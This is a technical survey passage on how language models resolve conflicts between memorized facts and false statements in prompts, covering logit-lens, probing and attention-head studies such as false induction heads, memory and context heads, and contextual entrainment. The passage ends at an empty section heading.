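A prompt can also mislead through examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Some prompts labeled every example correctly, while others consistently gave each class another class's label. The models then labeled a new item, and Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how accurate the answer would have been at each layer.

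In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples in the prompt were correct or incorrect. After what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. With incorrect examples, stopping early gave better answers than running the whole network, an effect they call "overthinking".

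They also set the outputs of different components to zero to test which part of the late layers lowered accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets when the examples were wrong.

| | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

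In GPT-J, removing late attention clearly recovers as much accuracy as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the MLP blocks has almost no effect. With correct examples, GPT-J scored 65.5% and lost about 1.5 points without its late layers. But the standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the gains for GPT2-XL are modest and those for GPT-NeoX could easily be due to chance.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to "false induction heads". Ordinary induction heads match repeated words, but these attend to earlier examples of the same class as the input and copy their labels. If "garlic" and "kale" are mislabeled in the prompt, for example, the heads copy that wrong label for "beet". The researchers scored each head by its total attention to labels from the input's class minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J,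 about 1% of the total, raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of five. Removing the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by 38.9% on average, and did little harm when the examples were correct. The effect carried over to 14 real datasets, although the researchers had chosen the heads using only a toy dataset about vegetables, sports and animals.

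Most of the gap remained, though, and the late layers may be doing more than spoiling a finished answer. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of models that learn from examples to add one to every sum, suggests that in both tasks the model first works out the ordinary answer and then applies a second step to it, inferred from the examples. On this view, the model needs the correct label in the middle layers as an intermediate result to produce the wrong one. The study also found two further groups of heads involved.

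A control experiment by Halawi and colleagues supports the idea that the early answer comes from memorized knowledge. When they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task, the early layers no longer beat chance. The letters have no prior connection with praise or complaint, so without trustworthy examples the model has no basis for choosing between them.

In these experiments, as in most of the iPhone prompts, the prompt overrides a true answer in the late layers. In belief bias, the opposite happens, and the model gives the believable answer even though the premises support a different one. If the timing is similar in logic problems, we would expect a believable verdict to appear in the middle layers, followed by a late correction too weak to change it, but none of these results show that this happens.

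### Why the logit lens can mislead in early layers

Apart from the interventions, nearly all of this evidence comes from the logit lens. To see what can go wrong, suppose that each later layer $k$ adds $F_k$ to the stream. The model's real output is then

$$W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big),$$

and the lens leaves out the sum. This would be fairly harmless if the later layers added nothing on average and every layer represented information in the same way. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found problems with both assumptions.

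If later layers always add roughly the same vector, the model can rely on it, and leaving it out makes some words look systematically too likely. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. The final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Representations also drift, so the direction that means "Google" at the end of the network may mean something else near the beginning. The drift accumulates with distance from the last layer, so early layers are the hardest to read. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often just returned the word the model had been given.

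Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the missing average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates between the layer's representation and the final one. Both are fitted so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible, which removes most of the bias.

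So a margin near zero in GPT-2's layers 0 to 4 could mean that those layers favor neither "Apple" nor "Google", or that they favor one in a form the lens can't read. The same is true of the first 15 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. This is less of a problem for Halawi and colleagues' results. They compared right and wrong examples at the same layer with the same lens, so a constant bias toward certain words would affect both. Belrose and colleagues also found overthinking with the tuned lens, including in BLOOM, where the ordinary lens works badly. Changing attention weights or removing heads has real effects whatever the lens shows, although a poor lens may lead researchers to pick the wrong heads.

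### When a conflict becomes detectable

Another way to read the early and middle layers is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from the model's activations. A probe doesn't require the information to be in the final layer's format. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) used probes on Llama3-8B in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They tested the model with NQ-Swap, a set of questions that each come with two versions of a passage, one with the original answer and one with another name swapped in.

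In the first layers, the probe could not distinguish a conflicting passage from an ordinary one. Its accuracy rose from about layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would use the passage or its memory, kept improving until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict first and resolves it afterwards. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026) repeated the first experiment in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* and got about 80% accuracy at layer 13.

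These layers come before those where the logit lens first showed either answer in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. A layer can therefore hold usable information about the conflict even when the logit lens shows neither answer there. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. As Halawi and colleagues point out, the logit lens at least finds answers along a direction that the model itself later uses, while a probe with thousands of dimensions can succeed by picking up something irrelevant. For example, it might detect only that a swapped name fits its passage badly.

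Probes trained on one kind of conflict between memory and prompt don't reliably work on another. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether Llama 3 models would answer from memory or from the prompt. On questions about capitals and Olympic winners, accuracy improved toward the later layers. They tested the same probes on programming tasks where the prompt stated that a familiar function was out of date. Accuracy was mostly near 50%, though it reached 80.65% in layers 18 to 21 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Since the probes mostly transferred poorly to code, there is little reason to assume that they would work on syllogisms.

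Even successful transfer can be misleading. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes on NQ-Swap and tested them on a different task, in which Qwen2.5-7B split biographies into separate claims. Yen had altered a year in each biography and told the model that it could correct mistakes. The probes had to distinguish claims in which the model restored the true year from those in which it copied the false one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.98 at the last layer and 0.53 at layer 22.

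The 0.98 is less convincing than it looks because random directions scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91 on the same claims at the last layer. After Yen corrected for having tested 21 layers, only the last layer's result beat the random directions, and that depended on how Yen drew the random directions.

Yen also found that the way NQ-Swap stores its examples can distort a probe's accuracy. If a random split puts one version of a question in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe is tested on a near-copy of a training example with the opposite label. At layer 8 this lowered accuracy to 24%, and keeping the pairs together raised it to 56%. This kind of error could make a signal seem to appear later than it does, so the exact layer at which a conflict becomes detectable is less certain than it looks from the probing curves.

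## Attention heads that favour memory or context

A layer can contain dozens of attention heads, and some may push toward the memorized answer while others push toward the stated one. Yu and colleagues looked for both kinds with their false-capital prompts. They made 62,992 of these by pairing about 250 country names with other countries' capitals. The model replied to each prompt with a whole sentence, and for the prompt about Poland, the researchers checked whether the reply contained "London" or "Warsaw".

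### Scoring one head at a time

Their main model, Pythia-1.4b, has 24 layers of 16 heads, 384 in total. Head attribution gives each head a score on each prompt.

The first step is to separate the heads. Each head in a layer produces a short vector $r_i$. The model joins the 16 vectors end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, which seems to mix them together. But multiplying by the whole matrix is the same as cutting it into 16 slices, multiplying each head's vector by its own slice, and adding up the results:

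$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16} W_O^{(i)} r_i.$$

Each term is what one head adds to the residual stream. The second step projects that term onto the two candidate words. Its dot product with the model's stored vector for each word, $u_{\text{London}}$ or $u_{\text{Warsaw}}$, gives the head's approximate contribution to that word's logit. The last step subtracts one from the other, which gives the same kind of margin that Ortu and colleagues used:

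$$d_i = u_{\text{London}} \cdot W_O^{(i)} r_i \;-\; u_{\text{Warsaw}} \cdot W_O^{(i)} r_i.$$

A positive score again favors the stated answer. A head that adds 3 to "London" and 1 to "Warsaw" scores 2, and so does a head that leaves "London" unchanged and lowers "Warsaw" by 2. The score can't distinguish a head that supplies an answer from one that suppresses the competing answer, as the two heads in GPT-2 small do. It also counts only the head's direct effect on the output, so a head that passes information to a later component may score close to zero and still have a large effect on the answer.

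Yu and colleagues scored the heads on 200 prompts. The model had given the stated answer on half and the memorized answer on the other half. Scores varied from prompt to prompt, but some heads consistently pushed the model toward the same type of answer. The researchers then changed the strength of the most promising heads and kept the memory head and the context head with the largest effects. The memory head was head 7 of layer 15, and the context head was in layer 19.

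### Turning down a memory head

A head's strength was changed by multiplying the information it copies by a number $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head, and a negative number reverses its contribution. The best value for the memory head was −0.7, so "turning down" the head meant making it push the model away from the memorized answer, which is a stronger intervention than removing the head.

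Across all the prompts, stated answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. Replies that gave neither city therefore fell from about 31% to 10%, which accounts for roughly a third of the gain in stated answers. Many of the original failures just repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

Strengthening the memory head worked poorly, raising memorized answers only to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention isn't enough because MLP blocks hold much of the factual knowledge. Another likely reason is that they included every country, whether or not the model had learned its capital, and a head can't retrieve a fact the model never learned.

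They also examined what the memory head can write. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices gives a fixed matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. They broke this matrix into its main directions and looked up the words closest to each. One direction gave "Italy" and "Naples", another "Greece" and "Athens", and another "Japan" and "Tokyo". The context head showed no such pattern. The memory head seems to write geographical associations rather than memorized facts in general. But a head in layer 11 had a similar effect on the answers without any clear geographical content, so geography may not be the whole explanation.

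The effect did not extend to other kinds of fact. The researchers applied the same change to CounterFact, a dataset that covers many subjects, where one prompt says that Google developed the Apple A5 chip. The model gave both the stated and the memorized answers less often, and other answers more often.

The wording of the replies also changed. The number beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 before the intervention to 57,440 after it, and 92% of the latter gave the stated city. Those that did made up about 84% of replies to all prompts, so nearly all the stated answers reproduced the prompt's opening statement. Yu and colleagues suspect that turning down the head makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, though they did not test this.

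### Finding heads by path patching

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used similar prompts but kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement. They focused mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 heads, and GPT-J.

They first blocked the last position from attending to different parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. In the early and middle layers, the last position needed the question's relation ("capital of") and then its subject ("France"). In the middle and late layers, it drew on the false statement, "The capital of France is Rome". When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made that answer more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the same statement made it less likely. The false statement therefore supported both answers, because the model could copy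 "Rome" from it or recall "Paris" from the word "France".

To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues began with a score based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each head. This score mixes in the influence of other heads, so they turned to path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head. For context heads, it has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
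2. Replace "Rome" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the model again, and record the heads' new outputs.
3. Go back to the original prompt and hold every head at its output from step 1, except for the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

The head's score is how much "Rome" loses of its lead over "Paris", averaged over the prompts:

$$S_c = \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{patched}}.$$

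A high score means the head carried information about "Rome" that helped make it the model's answer. For memory heads, the researchers left "Rome" in place, replaced "France" with the placeholder, and measured how much the lead of "Paris" shrank. The other heads stay fixed, so the score excludes any effect that passes through them. It does include effects that pass through later MLP blocks, which head attribution misses.

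Both kinds of head were mainly in the middle and late layers. In GPT-2 XL, attention blocks wrote the eventual answer mostly in layers 24 to 48, the second half of the network. With the logit lens, Fouilhé and colleagues also saw the two answers separate late.

Jin and colleagues concluded that memory heads and context heads may have mutually exclusive roles, and that these roles hold for every kind of fact. Their evidence was that removing heads they had identified using questions about capitals also shifted answers about official languages, countries and continents. But all of these questions are about places, so heads that handle only geography could produce the same result.

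Results on other subjects are mixed. In one test in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, researchers removed heads chosen using data on capitals, then asked the models about company headquarters. Memorized answers rose from 1% to 74% in LLaMA2-7B but only from 1% to 22% in Gemma-2b. Jin and colleagues say that the heads may have other functions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) treats "memory" and "context" as names for what a head mainly does, which is a safer reading.

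### Heads that change sides

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* tested whether a head keeps its role when the false information takes a different form. The test used capitals that Gemma-2b knew. In the one-line version, the prompt said that the capital of France is Beijing and then repeated the sentence without the city. In the passage version, several sentences described Beijing's landmarks and its place at the heart of France before the question.

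They removed heads one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal raised the probability of the stated city in the one-line version. The table shows how removing each of the top four heads changed the probability of each answer.

| Head removed | One line: stated | One line: memorized | Passage: stated | Passage: memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
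| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

With the one-line statement, removing any of the four heads made "Beijing" more likely. With the passage, removing either of the last two made "Beijing" less likely and "Paris" more likely. These two heads therefore reduced the model's preference for the stated answer in the first prompt but increased it in the second.

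Li, Chen and Tong call all four heads "context heads" because removing them in the one-line version favors the context, but by the definition that Yu's and Jin's groups use, a head that suppresses the stated answer is a memory head. Under either definition, two of the four heads reversed their role.

Removing whole attention or MLP blocks had equally inconsistent effects. Removing almost any block made the true answer less likely when the prompt contained no false statement, but more likely when it contained the persuasive passage. Across 26 layers, only six attention blocks and one MLP block made the true answer more likely on all three kinds of prompt when removed.

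The table covers only four heads in one small model, and the passage differs from the single line in several ways. The published example names Beijing three times and ends with an explicit question, so repetition or format might explain the reversal as well as coherence does. Any of these explanations would still count against giving heads fixed labels. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably.

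Removing too many heads can undo part of the gain from removing a few. Li, Chen and Tong identified heads that each made the true answer more likely when removed in the passage version, then removed several together. The probability of the true answer rose from 0.03 in the original model to 0.12 with the best head removed and 0.24 with the best three removed, but was only 0.14 with ten removed.

### One head with two jobs

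Li, Chen and Tong propose that influential heads hold memorized and contextual information in "superposition". They mean that a single head contributes to both the memorized and the stated answer, and that which contribution dominates depends on what the head receives from earlier layers. This is more specific than the word's usual meaning in interpretability research, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

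They show how this could work in a toy transformer with two layers and one head in each. We can apply it to "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". The first head gives every token a record of the token before it, so "London" is marked as following "is". At the final "is", the second head gives "London" an attention score of $C_1$ because it came after an earlier "is", and gives "Poland" a score of $C_2$ because the head stores a fact about that subject. It then adds "London" to the output with strength $C_3$, and "Warsaw", the stored fact, with strength $C_4$.

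Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the model answers "London" if

$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

and "Warsaw" if the inequality goes the other way. The same head supplies both candidates. Li, Chen and Tong also prove, for a simplified version, that ordinary training on copying and factual recall produces a head like this. Each task has a clear right answer during training, and the two come into conflict only when a later prompt calls for both.

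The toy model also shows why removing more heads can backfire. When "London" has the highest score, removing either head lowers that score, so both look like context heads. Once the first head is removed, though, "London" no longer carries the record that made it stand out, so the second head attends mostly to "Poland" and supplies "Warsaw". Removing the second head as well loses "Warsaw", the answer we were trying to recover. Something similar may explain the drop from 0.24 to 0.14 in Gemma-2b, although the researchers did not trace the interactions among those ten heads. Their intervention method runs the model twice to avoid the problem.

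### Words that gain from being mentioned

A model can also give a stated answer more support merely because it appears in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models raise the score of any word that has appeared in the prompt, relevant or not, an effect they call contextual entrainment.

They asked models simple questions, such as what color mangoes are on the inside, and put different text before each question. This text could be a related fact (bananas are white on the inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word, such as "Promotion". They then measured the score of the word the text introduced ("white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion"). The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B over 15 types of fact.

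| Text before the question | Logit of the mentioned word, without and with the text | Probability of the correct answer, without and with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| Unrelated fact | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
| Random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.38 → 0.34 |

A gain of 4 in a word's logit makes it about 55 times as likely relative to a word whose logit hasn't changed. The mentioned words usually started out so improbable that they remained unlikely answers. The random word's average probability, for example, rose from about 0.03% to 0.35%. The related fact even helped the correct answer, probably by making it clearer what kind of answer the question called for. All five models that Niu and colleagues tested showed the effect, including GPT-2 XL and a Llama model trained to follow instructions.

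*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect as a change in log-probability. For a word $w$, a context $c$ and a question $q$,

$$\Delta = \log P(w \mid c, q) - \log P(w \mid q),$$

and the hypothesis is that $\Delta$ is positive on average for every word in the context.

Unlike the copying that induction heads do, this doesn't require an earlier stretch of text to repeat. Meaning still affects the size of the effect, since false statements increased the likelihood of the words they introduced more than true ones did. For example, before a question about which continent Greece is in, "Japan is in Africa" increased the likelihood of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" increased the likelihood of "Asia".

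Niu and colleagues also searched for the heads responsible. They trained an on-off switch for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B to find a small set whose removal would increase the correct answer's lead over the mentioned word. For capitals, they found 36. Mentioning another country's capital raised that city's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 with these heads on, but only from 7.87 to 8.01 with them off. Switching them off had little effect on the model's performance on other tasks.

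Other types of fact gave different sets of 30 to 110 heads. Niu and colleagues conclude that the heads are specific to a type of fact rather than general to the model, which they contrast with the fixed roles that Jin's group proposed. But five repeat runs of the search on capitals found between 60 and 96 heads. Any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found, though chance would give less than 5%. Some of the variation between types of fact could therefore come from noise in the search.

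Switching off the same heads on a different type of fact is a better test. On questions about company headquarters, switching off the heads found for capitals increased the correct answer's lead from 3.94 to 6.81, while switching off the heads found for headquarters increased it to 14.68. This suggests that the two sets of heads overlap in function but are partly specialized.

### Why copying a word is not accepting a premise

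If a model reads that the capital of Poland is London and then answers "London", we can't tell why from the answer alone. The model may have used the statement as a premise, matched a repeated phrase and copied the next word, or given "London" a higher score just because the prompt mentioned it.

Evidence of entrainment supports this concern. Niu and colleagues told models that the capital of Germany is Moscow, then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Even fully accepting the statement would give a model no reason to answer "Moscow", but "Moscow" still became more likely. The same effect could explain some of the support for "London" in an experiment on Poland.

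One way to check is to compare the false statement with a sentence that mentions London without calling it Poland's capital. If the false statement makes "London" a more likely answer than the other sentence does, the model is responding to more than the mention of London, though this could still be phrase matching. A better test would be a question about a consequence that the prompt doesn't state, such as which river runs through Poland's capital. A model that uses the premise should answer "the Thames", which it can't copy from the prompt.

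Copying a word and using the prompt also seem to depend on partly different heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compares heads that copy words to the output with heads that control how much the model attends to relevant text. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only five heads ranked in the top 20 for both. The copying heads were spread throughout the network, while the others were mostly in the middle and late layers. A search for heads that promote "London" may therefore miss those that determine how much the model relies on the prompt.

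A model can also produce a memorized answer by copying it from the prompt. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both the true capital and a false one in the same prompt, it answered with the true one 97.6% of the time. Blocking different parts of the prompt indicated that the model was copying this answer from the text instead of recalling it from the country's name. Memory seems to have affected which of the two cities it copied. A head that copies from the prompt can therefore help the memorized answer, so we can't use the amount of copying to measure how much the model favours the prompt over its memory.

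Copying is even less informative with syllogisms, because "Some dogs are cats" and "No dogs are cats" both use words already in a prompt about dogs and cats. To tell which one follows, a model has to use the relationship between the categories given in the premises.

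## What tips a factual conflict toward memory or the prompt

Before changing any attention heads, Yu and colleagues looked for properties of the facts that predict whether a model answers "Warsaw" or "London". They expected a model to keep to a fact more firmly if its training text mentioned the subject more often. The Pythia models suit this test because their training text, the Pile, is public. They searched its 210 million documents for each country and each capital, and counted how often the two appeared in the same document.

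### Frequency and size

They sorted their false-capital prompts into ten equal groups by each count. The more common the country, the more often Pythia-1.4b gave the memorized answer. The model also adopted the prompt's city less often when that city was common, such as Beijing, than when it was obscure, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This held for both common and rare countries. The model may link Beijing so strongly to China that it is less likely to accept Beijing as another country's capital.

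Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, up to the largest Pythia model they tested, which has 2.8 billion parameters. The change began with the most common countries and reached the rarer ones only in bigger models. (Size works the other way when a prompt's examples have reversed labels.)

Both results may reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. A small model may never have learned the capital of a rarely mentioned country, in which case its answer doesn't show whether it relies more on memory or the prompt when the two conflict.

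### Preferring the prompt, or not knowing the answer

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 31 models they also examined with the logit lens. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, and smaller sets about five other kinds of fact. To check what each model knew, they removed the false statement and gave the model only the start of a sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is".

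In the check, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters completed none of the sentences about who wrote a book correctly. When one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, then, the prompt isn't overriding a memorized answer. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more of the capitals and official languages right, so a false statement about those does conflict with what they memorized.

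The next table shows how often the models gave the memorized answer when the prompt contradicted it, and how this rate varied with model size. The last column is the rank correlation between size and this rate, which would be 1 if a larger model always gave the memorized answer more often and 0 if size made no difference.

| Kind of fact | Average share of memorized answers | Correlation with model size |
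|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 30% | 0.48 |
| Official language | 58% | 0.43 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founder | 7% | 0.81 |
| All | 24% | 0.53 |

The correlation is weakest for capitals and languages, the two kinds of fact that most of the models can recall, so much of the size effect for other kinds of fact is probably due to larger models recalling more. A moderate correlation remains even for capitals, but the trend is uneven. Averaged over the ten frequency groups, the share of memorized capitals rises from about 3% in the smallest Pythia model to 64% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the largest that Yu and colleagues tested. It then falls to 34% at 6.9 billion parameters and rises to 44% at 12 billion.

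The frequency effect appeared in 17 of the 31 models. Since most companies don't publish their training data, Fouilhé and colleagues estimated frequency from a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia text. They counted a model as showing the effect if the correlation was at least 0.3 and memorized answers were at least 5 points more common for the most frequent countries than for the rarest. The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, where the correlations were 0.01 and 0.07.

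Qwen3-14B is weak evidence against a frequency effect because it gave the memorized answer on no more than 2.4% of prompts in any group, which left almost no variation to explain. The same model without post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) is more informative, because it gave the memorized answer on 21% to 32% of prompts in every group, with no upward trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have been trained on enough text to store even rare facts firmly, since its developers report using 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Their frequency estimates may also match Qwen3's training data poorly.

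### Post-training and the wording of the question

Post-training did not consistently make models more or less likely to give memorized answers. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it lowered the share of memorized answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3. In Ministral-3, it raised the share by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions and lowered it by 5.0 in the Reasoning versions. The differences were even larger on book authors, where the share fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size.

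To treat all the models alike in these comparisons, Fouilhé and colleagues left out the special formatting that assistants normally receive and allowed only ten tokens for the answer, so the Reasoning models could not reason before answering. Some of the apparent effect of post-training may come from how each model handles an unfamiliar format.

Format can have an effect that large. In another test, the researchers kept the false statement fixed, changed only the text after it, and recorded which of the two cities each model ranked as more likely. When the prompt continued with "What is the capital of Poland?" in a question-and-answer layout, Qwen3-14B ranked the stated city higher every time. With "The capital of Poland is", it ranked the memorized capital higher 71% of the time, and with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", 95% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the rate went from 2.1% to 95.2%.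 (The paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, but its results section reports 95.) "Of course" often introduces something that everybody knows, which may make the true capital a more natural continuation.

GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points across the five question wordings tested, while most newer families had models that varied by more than 80 points. Changing the wording could therefore completely change a ranking of models by how closely they follow the prompt.

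### Supporting passages, filler and the word "not"

All 31 models gave the answer stated in the prompt more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on the false claim replaced the single sentence stating it. The median increase was 19 percentage points. Qwen3-8B without post-training went from 39% to 97%, while several GPT-2 models were already above 90% and had little room to increase.

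In the larger Pythia models, a paragraph about plant cells had a similar effect, so the passage's influence may not depend on how convincing its content is. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of the plant-cell text between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's preference for the stated city rose from 29% to 93%. When they moved the text to the front, so that the false statement came immediately before the question, the figure was only 41%. We would expect the opposite if the model simply copied whatever it had read most recently.

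In Qwen3-4B, however, the biology paragraph lowered preference for the stated city by 28 points, and in the smallest Ministral-3 base model it did so by 39. A supporting passage therefore has a more dependable effect than added length alone, though in Pythia we can't tell how much of the gain comes from what the passage says. Repetition is simpler and has just as strong an effect. Stating the false capital twice brought preference for it to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.

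The researchers also made the false statement true by adding "not", as in "The capital of Poland is not London". A model that processed the negation correctly would be less likely to answer "London". The table shows how often three Pythia models still preferred the city named in the prompt.

| | "is London" | "is not London" | "is not London", then the biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 96% | 97% | 94% |
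| Pythia-2.8B | 29% | 9% | 64% |
| Pythia-12B | 51% | 9% | 26% |

The smallest model ignored the negation, which fits the earlier evidence that mentioning a word makes it more likely. The largest model responded to the negation. Pythia-2.8B did too, but with the unrelated paragraph added, it favored the city that the prompt had ruled out. So a model can give a high rate of "in-context" answers while using very little of what the context says.

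### Why there is no single preference

This makes it hard to say whether a model generally relies on memory or context. Qwen3-14B does both, depending on how the prompt continues after the false statement. We can still measure how strongly a model favors one under given conditions, but a measurement from one prompt format doesn't apply to another.

The task also matters. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established each model's existing answer to a question, then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about what caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party. They used the same passages in several tasks. In one, they told the model to answer only from the passage, and in another, only from its own knowledge.

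GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six models, relied too much on the passage when told to use its own knowledge, and too little when told to use the passage. When it had to use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it had to use the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. Conflict hardly affected any model's ability to copy a sentence from the passage.

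The 33.7% should be interpreted with care because the plausible contradictions came from datasets in which a question has more than one defensible answer. A model that moved to the alternative may have switched for a good reason, though it still didn't follow the instruction. Sun and colleagues also tried stronger and weaker instructions, which changed overall accuracy but not the pattern.

A model's certainty about a fact may matter less than we would expect from the frequency results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes many of the contradictory findings in this field to differences in the situations researchers studied. When the prompt supplied a single source and did nothing to bring up the model's own answer, four of the five models followed the source at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most certain of.

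### Reasoning from a false premise

In nearly all these experiments, a model could give the stated answer by copying a word from the prompt. Reasoning from a premise can also require combining it with remembered facts. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside one remembered fact (Paris is in France) and use another (the Eiffel Tower is in Paris).

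GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking answered yes-or-no questions about chains of cause and effect, where guessing would score 50%. When the premise matched the models' memorized knowledge, accuracy was 90% or higher. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy without further training was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted their memorized knowledge, accuracy fell to nearly 50%. Writing out the reasoning did not solve the problem, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples helped only slightly.

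GPT-5 Thinking did no better than chance, which is surprising for such a capable model, and the questions may be part of the reason. In one, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the model has to decide whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But the premise doesn't specify which other facts about rain still hold, and one version of the prompt invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context". A model that answered no might have understood the premise but used more real-world knowledge than the researchers intended.

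Yamin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training small transformers from scratch on an invented set of linked facts. The models first learned to combine two memorized facts. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a false premise. In some questions, the premise changed the first step, as in "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" In others, it changed the second step, as in the Eiffel Tower question. In the rest, the premise was irrelevant.

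The models quickly learned the shortcut of repeating the name given in the premise. This always works when the premise changes the second step, since "Italy" is already in the prompt, but it fails on the language question, where the answer is "Spanish". The models never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although a third of the fine-tuning examples were of that kind, so they had learned to use the premise but not to recognize when it applied. When the researchers mixed questions with premises into the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind. A transformer can therefore learn this sort of reasoning, but it is difficult to add after the original training.

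A false premise may strengthen a model's recall of the fact it contradicts. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) identified the individual MLP units most important for recalling a given fact, such as that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the models were then asked where the author of *Middlemarch* died, those units were more active if the prompt began by naming Jean Genet as the author than if it began with an unrelated statement. The study interprets this as greater confidence in the stored fact. But the false statement also mentions *Middlemarch* and its author, which alone could trigger recall, just as "France" in a false statement about its capital helps a model recall "Paris".

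### Two ways for the reasoning to fail

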